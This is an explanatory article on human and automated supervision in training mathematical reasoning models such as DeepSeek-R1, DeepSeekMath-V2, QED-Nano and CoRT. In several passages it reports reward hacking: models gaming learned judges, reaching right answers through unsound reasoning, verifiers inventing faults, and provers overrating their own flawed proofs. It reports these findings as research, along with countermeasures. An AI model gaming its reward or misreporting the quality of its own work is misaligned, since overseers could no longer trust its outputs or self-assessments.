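R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and training ran for 10,400 updates. On AIME 2024, an American high-school competition with numerical answers, its success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, it rose from about 55% to 90%. The traces also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Nobody supplied examples of this self-checking during reinforcement learning, but the base model had probably seen some before, since its training text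 included a lot of mathematics and many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

In DeepSeek's early experiments with reinforcement learning on final answers, models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, while models of 32 billion and more did. Even a 32-billion-parameter model did better with imitation, scoring 72.6% on AIME 2024 after supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples generated with R1, compared with 47.0% after reinforcement learning on answers.

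### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

DeepSeek also tried process reward models while developing R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping them but reports no scores from these attempts to support those reasons.

The first is that it's hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning. Solutions to school mathematics problems divide fairly naturally into lines, but a trace of 10,000 tokens may include an idea that is tried, dropped and picked up again much later.

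DeepSeek also found it hard to determine whether a given step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale. The Qwen team's results, published the same month, support the worry about automatic labels, at least those that come from sampled continuations. Long traces make steps even harder to judge. When explaining why it preferred GRPO to an older method, DeepSeek notes that a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial trace is a poor predictor of the outcome. A process reward model has similar trouble judging a wrong step that the reasoning model corrects 2,000 tokens later.

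The last reason is reward hacking, which DeepSeek calls inevitable once a trained model supplies the step rewards. Retraining that model in response takes more computation and complicates the process. "Inevitable" is probably too strong, because Cheng and colleagues later trained successfully on step scores by changing how the scores were combined. DeepSeek also says its failures don't show that the approach can't work. It still considered process reward models good at choosing among finished attempts and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

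### What people edited in R1's training data

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the final R1 easier to read, DeepSeek collected thousands of these traces and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote traces in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote many more, using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on this data before starting reinforcement learning.

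The annotators edited the reasoning for style and were not asked to find its mistakes. DeepSeek says it did this mainly for user experience, because people find first-person reasoning more engaging. It also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

The first model trained this way followed instructions much better than R1-Zero, scoring 71.7% against 46.6% on a test of precise instructions. But it scored only 59.0% on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the rewritten dataset. Further training brought the final R1 to 79.8% on AIME, but it still scored lower than R1-Zero on a 2024 Chinese olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). These results give little evidence that the edited traces improved the model's mathematics.

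People also helped later, when DeepSeek fine-tuned the model again on about 600,000 of the model's own reasoning traces, filtered for correctness, and about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other work. For some of these 200,000 examples, a model wrote out its thinking before the answer, and human annotators verified the output.

### The best case for checking only answers

DeepSeek scored about 5.3 million attempts while training R1-Zero, roughly 70 times as many as people labelled for PRM800K. Scoring each one only required comparing it with a stored answer or running some tests. DeepSeek puts the computing cost at $202,000 for R1-Zero and $294,000 for the whole of R1, assuming $2 per hour for each processor and excluding the training of the base model. Even at one minute per attempt, an expert would have needed almost 90,000 hours to grade them all.

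Fixed rules are also harder to game than a trained judge. DeepSeek used trained judges only for general requests, where no rule could decide what a good response was. When it trained the model with rewards from its helpfulness judge, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore limited rewards from trained judges to the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage.

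However, a rule that checks final answers depends on a correct answer key, and for very hard questions the key itself needs expert attention. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI, and found that the official answer to 16 of them was wrong or physically impossible.

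There is a theoretical argument for outcome-only reward as well. One might expect a model to need far fewer attempts if it gets a reward for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions the saving is limited. Their proof gives a recipe for turning total rewards into step rewards:

1. Take a set of attempts with a total reward for each, and divide it in half.
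2. On the first half, find the step-scoring function whose scores add up as closely as possible to the totals.
3. Use that function to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half.
4. Run any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

The best-fitting function can locate mistakes that nobody has marked because attempts that contain a false claim usually fail. Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model could locate unmarked mistakes for the same reason.

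The recovered step rewards can then estimate how well a new model $\pi$ would do. If $J(\pi)$ is its true average reward and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ is the estimate, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt, $n$ is the number of attempts in the data, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate scoring functions. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, apart from a constant factor". For a given accuracy, the guarantee requires $n$ to grow with $H^3$, so doubling the length of the attempts requires eight times as many attempts. That is a lot of data, but far less than the exponential growth a simpler analysis would suggest.

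The result rests on three conditions:

- **Coverage.** The data must include the steps that the new model will take. The number $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a step in some situation and how often the data contains that step in that situation. If the data never contains it, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty.
- **A suitable scoring function.** The true reward must be one of the candidates.
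- **Additivity.** The total reward must be the sum of the true step rewards.

The coverage condition is hard for language models to meet. If a "situation" means the whole text so far, two attempts never share a situation after they diverge, so covering every step is as hard as covering every complete attempt. Step-level feedback normally needs coverage too, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds. But the guarantee becomes very weak unless the model can treat similar texts as the same situation.

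Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision does better in practice, the likely reason is a weakness in the algorithms rather than a basic lack of information in the outcomes. They also prove that the change in expected reward a step brings is a sound process reward, but that using only the expected reward after the step can lead to a worse model. *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels, which are made from sampled continuations, estimate the expected reward after the step.

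A reward for the correct answer meets the theorem's additivity condition if every step except the last has a true reward of zero, but those step rewards then don't measure whether the steps are sound. The theorem is about how quickly a model can learn to maximise a given reward. It doesn't show that a model rewarded for correct answers will learn to reason soundly, because answers can be right when the reasoning is wrong.

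### Right answers from wrong reasoning

R1 often got the right answer without a sound argument. Jiaxing Guo, Wenjie Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, gave competition problems to R1 and to QwQ-32B, another model trained with outcome-based rewards. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then read the models' solutions, with the official solutions available for reference. Each annotation went through three rounds of review by different people.

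| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The answers were right 80% of the time, but only half of the right answers had sound reasoning, and on the IMO problems none did. Typical faults were guessing a general rule from a few cases and assuming what the argument was supposed to prove.

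The annotators were strict and counted an unjustified conclusion as a fault even if it was true, which may not matter to someone who only needs a number. Jiaxing Guo and colleagues see the gap as a form of reward hacking, in which the models learned shortcuts because training rewarded only answers. That is plausible, but they did not test a comparable model trained on its reasoning, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from the reward.

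Newer models look much better in a different test. Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempt 79 of the physics questions. Of 154 correct answers, 24 (16%) had at least one false statement in the working. Any false statement counted, even in an idea the model later abandoned, but a plausible claim without a proof did not. The competition problems were graded by different rules, so we can't tell from these results how much models improved. Faulty reasoning matters most when the task requires a complete argument and not just a correct result.

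Proofs are the extreme case for answer-only reward because a proof consists entirely of its argument. R1's training included no reward for proofs.

### Teaching a model to grade proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to provide that reward. They report that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and then judge them valid, even when the flaws are obvious. So they had to improve how proofs were judged before they could train a better prover.

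They collected 17,503 problems from the contest archives of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an existing DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs for them. Mathematical experts then graded a random sample of the proofs on a scale with three values:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
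- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

Shao and colleagues don't say how many proofs the experts graded, so it is unknown how much expert time this step took. The experts gave each proof one overall grade, without marking individual steps or writing corrections for the prover to learn from.

The grades served to train a *verifier*, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and then gives a score. It did not see a reference solution. If the expert's grade was $s$ and the verifier's score was $s'$, the verifier's reward was

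$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that its report had the required format. A score of 0.5 for a proof that the expert had graded 0 would earn half the reward.

This reward had the same weakness as rewarding R1 for final answers. The verifier could get full reward for a correct score while listing faults that didn't exist. To prevent this, experts also graded a set of the verifier's reports, judging whether the reported faults were real and whether they justified the score. DeepSeek trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to imitate these judgments, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct score based on invented faults earned little or nothing.

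The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. These quality figures may be somewhat too high, because they came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied part of the reward.

### Rewarding the prover

Next, DeepSeek trained the prover, with the verifier's score as the reward. There was a further difficulty, because when the prover had to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore asked it to write a proof followed by a report on that proof, in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

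$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}.$$

$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the prover's own score was to the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ measures the quality of the prover's report. If the report is perfect, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
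|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover always earns a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing it. This encourages the prover to look for flaws in its work and fix them before it finishes.

The verifier reads the finished proof but not the long reasoning trace before it, and GRPO applies a single advantage to the whole attempt. Expert knowledge made the reward depend on the proof's argument, but it didn't help with credit assignment inside the trace, which R1's reward also lacks.

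### When automatic labels replaced the experts

A better prover makes subtler mistakes, and a verifier trained on older proofs may miss them. DeepSeek therefore alternated between training the two models, and needed grades for new proofs each time. Human grading became slower as the problems got harder. To speed this up, DeepSeek first ran the verifier several times on each proof and showed the experts the faults it reported, so that they could check those instead of searching for faults themselves.

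This led to a procedure with no experts in it:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent reports on a proof.
2. For each report that claims a fault, the meta-verifier judges $m$ times whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If at least $k$ confirmed reports agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. Any other proof is thrown out or goes to a human expert.

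In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no figures.

Repeated reports help if a fault is easy to overlook. If each report has a 10% chance of catching it, the chance that 64 reports all miss it is about 0.1%. Repetition doesn't help with a kind of mistake that the verifier never recognises. A proof whose only faults are of that kind gets a perfect score of 1 however many reports there are, and the meta-verifier can't correct the score because it only examines faults that a report has claimed. The prover could then learn to make that mistake more often. Having experts occasionally grade proofs with a perfect score would be one way to catch this.

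### Results in competitions

For each of the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs and 64 reports on each proof. It then revised the best proofs using the reports, and repeated this up to 16 times. Experts graded the final proofs.

It solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025, a gold-medal result. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and got partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It could not solve the remaining IMO-level problems, but in most cases it correctly identified what was wrong with its own attempt.

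DeepSeek also reports that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems when limited to one attempt at a time. But DeepSeek graded those results with its own verifier, and it had trained the prover to score well with that verifier. The competition results are better evidence because people graded them.

The results show that training with a learned grader can produce very strong proofs, but not how much the expert grades contributed. Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparison model without those grades, and the long search at test time accounts for some of the success.

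### QED-Nano, and what other laboratories disclose

Qu, Setlur and colleagues wrote in *QED-Nano* (April 2026) that the training behind the proprietary systems with gold-level IMO results remained largely undisclosed. DeepSeek published its method and model but not the training data, which makes the work hard to reproduce. For other work without checkable answers, such as writing, R1's developers scored helpfulness with a model trained on 66,000 comparisons made by another DeepSeek model. Qu and colleagues point to a newer approach from 2025, in which a model grades each response against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria.

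They applied this to proofs with a 4-billion-parameter model, and released the data and code. Competition organisers and forum users had written the problems and solutions, but language models did nearly all the other work. DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 7,500 example proofs for supervised fine-tuning, so the small model probably learned some of the DeepSeek experts' judgment indirectly. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with marks out of seven for intermediate results, a list of claims that get no marks, and deductions for particular gaps. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model graded the small model's attempts against these schemes.

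Partial marks reduce the zero-advantage problem. Suppose eight attempts at a proof all fail, but one earns 3 marks, another earns 1, and the rest earn none. If only complete proofs earned a reward, every advantage would be zero. With partial marks, the average is 0.5, so the best attempt is 2.5 marks above average and the model can learn from it.

The table gives average grades in percent. IMO-ProofBench and ProofBench consist of proofs, and IMO-AnswerBench has problems with final answers.

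| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (4 billion parameters) | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| QED-Nano, after reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano with extra computation at test time | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (685 billion parameters) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

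On IMO-ProofBench, almost all of the gain from training came from imitating DeepSeekMath-V2. Reinforcement learning with rubrics added about 12 points on ProofBench. It also added 10 points on problems with final answers, although training never rewarded final answers alone.

The near-tie with DeepSeekMath-V2 comes from extra computation. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes the procedure. The model writes a pool of proofs, repeatedly merges random selections of them into new ones, and then compares the remaining proofs in pairs until one is left. On IMO-ProofBench, this used about 22 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

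Imitation also made the small model's output too long. After fine-tuning on proofs of at most 45,000 tokens, the model often produced hundreds of thousands of tokens, repeating itself until it reached its length limit, especially when its proof was wrong. Qu and colleagues attribute this to training on text from a much stronger model, which the small model could copy in style but not in substance. Reinforcement learning then shortened the output.

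Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs in these benchmarks and had also written the marking schemes for training, so QED-Nano might have learned to match Gemini's grading preferences. An experienced human evaluator read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of this. The evaluator agreed with Gemini on most problems, although Gemini sometimes gave slightly higher grades. The evaluator rejected one proof, a long calculation for an IMO 2025 problem, that Gemini had graded much higher.

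Even with partial marks, some problems were too hard to use, so Qu and colleagues removed those on which the starting model never succeeded in 128 attempts. They suggest that hints from a reference solution or marking scheme during training might make such problems solvable.

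## CoRT: hints placed by hand in thirty reasoning traces

In CoRT (Code-Optimized Reasoning Training), people intervened in the reasoning itself, whereas DeepSeek's experts graded finished proofs and its annotators rewrote reasoning traces only to improve their style. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how, for only 30 problems, annotators read the model's trace, found where it went astray and typed in a hint, a sentence from which the model then continued. The hints contain no mathematics because they correct wasteful habits, not false statements.

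### Calculating by hand and rechecking the computer

Language models make mistakes in long exact calculations that a computer does instantly. With a code interpreter, a model can avoid these mistakes by writing Python in the middle of its reasoning. The interpreter runs the code, and the output goes into the trace for the model to use.

Li and colleagues, a group from Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities, first tried to get DeepSeek-R1 to use an interpreter with a method they call prompt-hint. They described the interpreter in the prompt and began R1's reasoning with a sentence about solving the problem "step by step using multiple python code calls". On 100 problems, adding this sentence raised the rate of code use from 50% to 90%. The sentence is the same for every problem, so nobody has to read a trace.

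R1 now wrote code, but it often did the same calculation twice. Sometimes it worked through a complicated calculation in words before writing a program to check the result. At other times it ran the program first and then repeated the calculation in words to check the output. Both habits make the trace much longer, though they don't necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

Each habit had a typical hint. When the model started a tedious calculation, the annotator inserted "It looks tedious, and we can use python code to simplify the reasoning", and then the opening of a code block. When it started to recheck the output, the hint was "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations".

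Li and colleagues discouraged the model from rechecking arithmetic but still wanted it to check the logic of its programs. In the earlier example of multiples of 4 and 6, Python would correctly count 41 multiples of 24, but the answer would be wrong because the program should have counted multiples of 12. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues found in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) that models that reason well with an interpreter verify intermediate results and revise failed attempts more often than weaker ones. Adding these behaviours to the training data improved two of the three models they trained.

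### The hint loop

The annotators worked through each problem in a loop:

1. The model writes a complete attempt, using the interpreter.
2. An annotator reads it. If it shows neither habit, the trace is finished.
3. Otherwise, the annotator finds the step where the fault begins and inserts a hint there.
4. The model continues from the hint, and the annotator reads the new version.

The loop stops when the annotator accepts the trace or the effort allotted to the problem runs out. As in HG-DAgger, a person decides when to step in, and the correction starts from a point the model reached by itself. But the CoRT annotator writes only a sentence before handing control back. The hint is worded like the model's own reasoning and stays in the trace, so fine-tuning on the trace also teaches the model to write such hints unprompted.

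One of the 30 problems comes from AIME 2023. Two parallelepipeds (slanted boxes) have different shapes, but every face of both is a rhombus with diagonals $\sqrt{21}$ and $\sqrt{31}$. The task is to find $m+n$, where $m/n$ is the ratio of the larger volume to the smaller in lowest terms.

The sides of the rhombus have length $s=\sqrt{21/4+31/4}=\sqrt{13}$, and its angles have cosines of $5/26$ and $-5/26$. Each box has a corner where three equal angles meet. Their cosine $c$ is $5/26$ in one box and $-5/26$ in the other, and the volume is

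$$V = s^3\sqrt{1-3c^2+2c^3}.$$

Working out the two volumes by hand requires cubing $5/26$ and simplifying the square roots of large fractions. When the model started to do this, the annotator inserted the first hint. The model then wrote a short program, which returned $63\sqrt{2}/2$ and $31\sqrt{2}$. The second hint stopped it from verifying these values by hand. The ratio is $63/62$, so the answer is $63 + 62 = 125$. The two hints made the trace about 5,000 tokens shorter than the prompt-hint version.

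Li and colleagues tried to automate this work by asking R1 and another DeepSeek model, V3, to find the right places for hints, but the results weren't precise enough. The annotators mainly contributed the choice of where to put hints, since the hints themselves are close to stock phrases. Choosing a place probably takes some judgment, because a model shouldn't call a program to add 21 and 31, and a long calculation may look simple at first. But stock phrases spared the annotators the difficulty that Uesato and colleagues met when they asked people to write replacement steps. Li and colleagues don't say who placed the hints or how long it took.

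### From 30 traces to 830, and then to a smaller model

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the 30 traces, going through the set 40 times. R1 wrote the traces, and DeepSeek had already trained this model to imitate R1, so R1's text was probably close to what the model would write itself.

The next step was rejection fine-tuning, in which the new model made several attempts at each of 820 other mathematics problems. The researchers discarded every attempt that had a wrong answer or showed either of the wasteful habits. The remaining attempts and the original 30 traces made a set of 830 examples for another round of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues don't explain how they detected the habits in so many attempts, which matters because language models had not been precise enough to place the hints. They also give conflicting accounts of whether this round started from the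 original model or from the one already trained on the 30 traces.

They didn't have the computing power for reinforcement learning on a model of this size. Instead, they distilled it, fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on examples for about 10,000 problems, and then trained the small model with GRPO. The reward was

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{code}},$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{code}}$ is −1 if every program in the attempt fails to run and 0 otherwise. A correct answer therefore earns 1, or 0.9 if none of the code worked.

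The penalty was meant to prevent endless loops of failing code. It raised the small model's best score on AIME 2024 from 38.3% to 41.0%, but a penalty of 0.5 made training less stable. Even a small penalty can have a large effect when every answer in a group is wrong. If one of eight wrong attempts contains only failing code, the standard GRPO formula gives it an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38 each, so training reinforces seven wrong attempts.

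This reward does not depend on when the model turns to code or whether it rechecks the output. The hand-placed hints could affect this stage only through its starting model.

### What the hints improved

Li and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 800 prompt-hint traces, which R1 wrote after the fixed opening sentence. The table shows accuracy in percent. The average covers AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and three other sets of mathematics problems.

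| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model, without an interpreter) | – | 72.9 | 59.0 | 77.5 |
| Traces with hand-placed hints | 30 | 72.1 | 60.2 | 77.8 |
| The same traces plus the model's filtered attempts | 830 | 76.7 | 67.1 | 81.3 |
| Traces with the fixed opening hint | 800 | 77.3 | 65.0 | 81.8 |

Training on the 30 traces alone left average accuracy almost unchanged but cut token use by about 30%. Accuracy rose only after the model had also trained on its own filtered attempts. That gain of 3.8 points over the starting model just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), while the reduction in tokens is far too consistent to be chance. Part of the accuracy gain may come from having an interpreter.

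The fixed opening hint did slightly better on average, and nobody had to read a trace to place it. However, on AIME 2024, the model trained on 830 examples reached about the same accuracy with 40% to 50% fewer tokens. More than two thirds of the fixed-hint model's programs checked results it had already worked out in words, compared with about half of the other model's.

Neither method seems to have enabled the model to solve new problems. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. On AIME 2024, it levelled off at 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems, for the starting model and all the trained versions. The model trained on 830 examples reached that level with eight attempts per problem, while the others needed two to four times as many. One would expect this result because hints about when to use a computer don't help a model that lacks the key mathematical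 idea.

The results for the small models were similar. Before reinforcement learning, the model distilled from the hand-hinted one averaged 51.2%, and the one distilled from the prompt-hint model averaged 50.5%. Afterwards, they averaged 56.4% and 58.3%. The hand-hinted version still used about a third fewer tokens on AIME 2024 (an average of 6,684, compared with 9,891), although the reward didn't depend on length. The hints are most useful when tokens are limited. With a limit of 4,000 tokens and no reinforcement learning, the hand-hinted version solved 22.7% of AIME 2024 and the prompt-hint version solved 11.0%.

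Rewarding only the final answer also changed how often the models used code. During reinforcement learning, the prompt-hint version rose from 1.9 programs per attempt to about 2.7, while the hand-hinted version fell from 4.4 to about 3.5. This training narrowed the gap without further human input.

The better habits may carry over to other subjects. On graduate-level chemistry questions, the model trained on 830 examples scored 47.5%, compared with 40.6% for the starting model, and used 29% fewer tokens. In 81% of cases, it used RDKit, a chemistry library that wasn't in its training examples or prompts. Li and colleagues didn't test the prompt-hint model on these questions, so the improvement may come from learning to use an interpreter at all, rather than from the better habits.

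The hand-placed hints therefore shortened the model's reasoning, with little sign that they improved accuracy. Even the saving in tokens might have been possible without them, because Li and colleagues never applied their filter to attempts by the prompt-hint model. That model probably avoids both habits some of the time, so with enough attempts per problem, the filter might have collected hundreds of short, correct traces without an annotator. If a model trained on those traces did as well, the hand-placed hints would have been unnecessary. If efficient attempts were too rare to collect, that would show that the 30 traces were needed to make them common. A second control, training on the same 30 problems without the hand-placed hints, would separate the effect of the hints from that of seeing an interpreter in use.

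### Human sentences and whole human solutions

Thirty traces with a few human sentences in them can change a model's habits, but solutions written entirely by experts were less effective than a reasoning model's traces in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025). Former competition contestants solved 50 problems and wrote down their thinking in detail. After fine-tuning on these solutions, a 32-billion-parameter model with no previous training in long reasoning solved 5.5% of 256 competition problems, compared with 19.3% after fine-tuning on 50 traces of similar length from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model.

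The contestants revised their solutions three times, first adding marked false starts, then adding simple special cases, and finally putting the steps in the order someone might discover them. The scores after each revision were 5.0%, 3.9% and 4.5%. Du and colleagues suspect that the mixture of personal styles partly explains the low scores. When a language model edited the final versions, the score rose to at most 10.0%.

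*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) offers the more general explanation that models learn best from text close to what they would write themselves. A 2-billion-parameter model reached 17% on the MATH test set when fine-tuned on human solutions, compared with 23% when fine-tuned on a larger model's solutions. The small model's loss started higher on the human solutions, meaning it predicted their text less well. Results improved when a language model paraphrased the human solutions.

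Hints may have an advantage here because a CoRT annotator adds only a few sentences to a trace of several thousand tokens, and a model writes the rest. But the experiments aren't directly comparable, since Du and colleagues were trying to turn a base model into a reasoning model, while Li and colleagues started with one that already reasoned well.

### Whether to keep traces with wrong answers

CoRT's filter discarded every attempt with a wrong final answer, as rejection fine-tuning normally does. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such traces are worth keeping. It uses "hint" differently from CoRT, to mean the opening part of a reasoning model's own trace, so no person writes the hints. The researchers show longer and longer openings to a related model that doesn't use long reasoning, until it answers correctly. The training example includes only the part of the trace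 that the related model needed, so it contains almost no reasoning if that model needed no hint. If the related model never succeeds, the example keeps the whole trace. Training on about 1,000 such examples taught reasoning models to write less on easier problems.

In one experiment, Fan and colleagues compared training on the full set with training on only the 421 traces that had correct answers. The model trained on the full set scored 50.0% against 43.3% on AIME 2025, and 53.3% against 33.3% on HMMT 2025, another competition. This is weak evidence that the full set is better. Each test has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap is two problems, and the full set was more than twice as large. In the main evaluation, which averaged 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same model trained on the full set scored only 32.7% on HMMT. The untrained model scored 73.3% on AIME, much higher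 than both trained versions.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives better support from a larger experiment. A model wrote 48,000 solutions to 3,000 problems, of which 22,222 were correct and 25,778 incorrect. Across several base models, training only on the incorrect solutions produced 97.7% of the accuracy that training on the correct ones did. The models didn't simply memorise the wrong answers, since a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on incorrect solutions improved by 21.5 points on those same problems, compared with 23.3 points after training on correct ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learn how to organise a long argument, which an incorrect solution can also demonstrate.

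Incorrect solutions helped most when correct ones were scarce. With 512 correct solutions, adding five incorrect solutions per correct one raised a small model's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%, although the model also trained more because the set was larger. At a scale similar to CoRT's first stage, Du and colleagues got 21.2% by training on 50 model-written traces with wrong answers, about the same as with 50 traces with correct answers.

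The pattern doesn't hold for every task. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, Chandra and colleagues found that training on incorrect solutions raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score from near zero to 16%, while training on correct ones raised it to 36%. Wrong answers may matter less for CoRT, whose traces teach a model when to use a tool it can already operate. Its filter for wasteful habits could then matter more than its filter for wrong answers, but Li and colleagues always applied the two together.

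## Intervention training: replacing the first wrong step

CoRT's annotators could use stock phrases because they were correcting habits, but a mathematical mistake needs its own correction, and writing one requires reading the trace and knowing how to solve the problem. In intervention training (InT), the model writes that correction itself. Yang and colleagues gave a model its failed attempt and a full correct solution to the same problem, and had it find the first mistake and write one step to replace it. They fine-tuned the model on these replacement steps and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They published the method in January 2026 and presented it that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

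No person read the model's attempts in order to write corrections. The human expertise is in the reference solutions. Most problems came from three public collections (Polaris, AceReason-Math and Omni-MATH), which already included solutions to most of them. Gemini wrote the remaining solutions, apparently including all those for IMO-AnswerBench, one of the benchmarks used for QED-Nano. Yang and colleagues say that people, and occasionally a stronger model, wrote the solutions, but they don't give numbers.

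The original idea was to save experts' time. An earlier workshop version, *Patching Gaps In LLM Reasoning With Interventional Training*, proposes that an "oracle", such as a human, comment on a single step, which takes much less work than writing a full trace. The prototype used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the oracle, while the final version uses the model being trained.

### From a failed attempt to a corrected step

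The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 4 billion parameters. The researchers split each of its attempts into numbered steps at the line breaks, and then followed this procedure:

1. The model attempts a problem and gets the wrong answer.
2. It receives the problem, its attempt and the reference solution, and checks the steps one by one.
3. It names the first critical error, meaning a false statement or invalid inference that ruins the current line of reasoning and that the attempt never corrects.
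4. It writes a replacement step, worded as part of the attempt, that sketches what to do next without giving the answer.
5. The researchers discard replacements that contain the final answer. The model continues 32 times from each of the others, and a replacement is kept if at least one continuation succeeds.

DeepSeek objected to scoring steps because a reasoning model often corrects itself much later. InT avoids this problem because the model checks a finished attempt, which shows whether a mistake was corrected. InT replaces only the first error because later errors often follow from it. In the example of multiples of 4 and 6, steps 13 to 20 need no separate correction once step 12 is right.

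One published example concerns an infinite sequence of whole numbers that never settles into a repeating pattern. The task is to find the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms. The answer is 2,026, because a sequence with at most $k$ different blocks of length $k$ must eventually repeat, but some non-repeating sequences have exactly $k+1$. One of these is the Fibonacci word, a sequence of 0s and 1s that begins 0100101001001. It has three different blocks of length two, which are 00, 01 and 10.

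Step 14 of the model's reasoning contained the false claim that a sequence with finitely many different blocks must eventually repeat. The model generated about 130 more steps and concluded that the answer was infinity. The replacement step was to consider the Fibonacci word, a sequence of only 0s and 1s that has exactly $k+1$ blocks of length $k$.

This nearly gives the answer away, since the model only has to substitute 2,025 for $k$. The replacement passed the check for leaked answers because 2,026 doesn't appear in it. The model's explanation of the error was also muddled. It wrote that the false claim holds for sequences with finitely many values, then gave a counterexample, the Fibonacci word. But it had found the right step to replace, and the replacement was a step toward the correct answer.

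### How often one step rescues an attempt

Before any training, Yang and colleagues tested the replacement steps on 334 Omni-MATH problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They compared continuing from the replacement step with continuing from the original mistake and from several other starting points.

| Starting point | Success rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.10% | 40 |
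| The steps before the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| The steps before the error and the original wrong step | 0.07% | 29 |
| The steps before the error and a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| The steps before the error and a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |
| The same, with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model as the writer | 2.65% | 73 |
| The same, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the writer | 2.87% | 101 |

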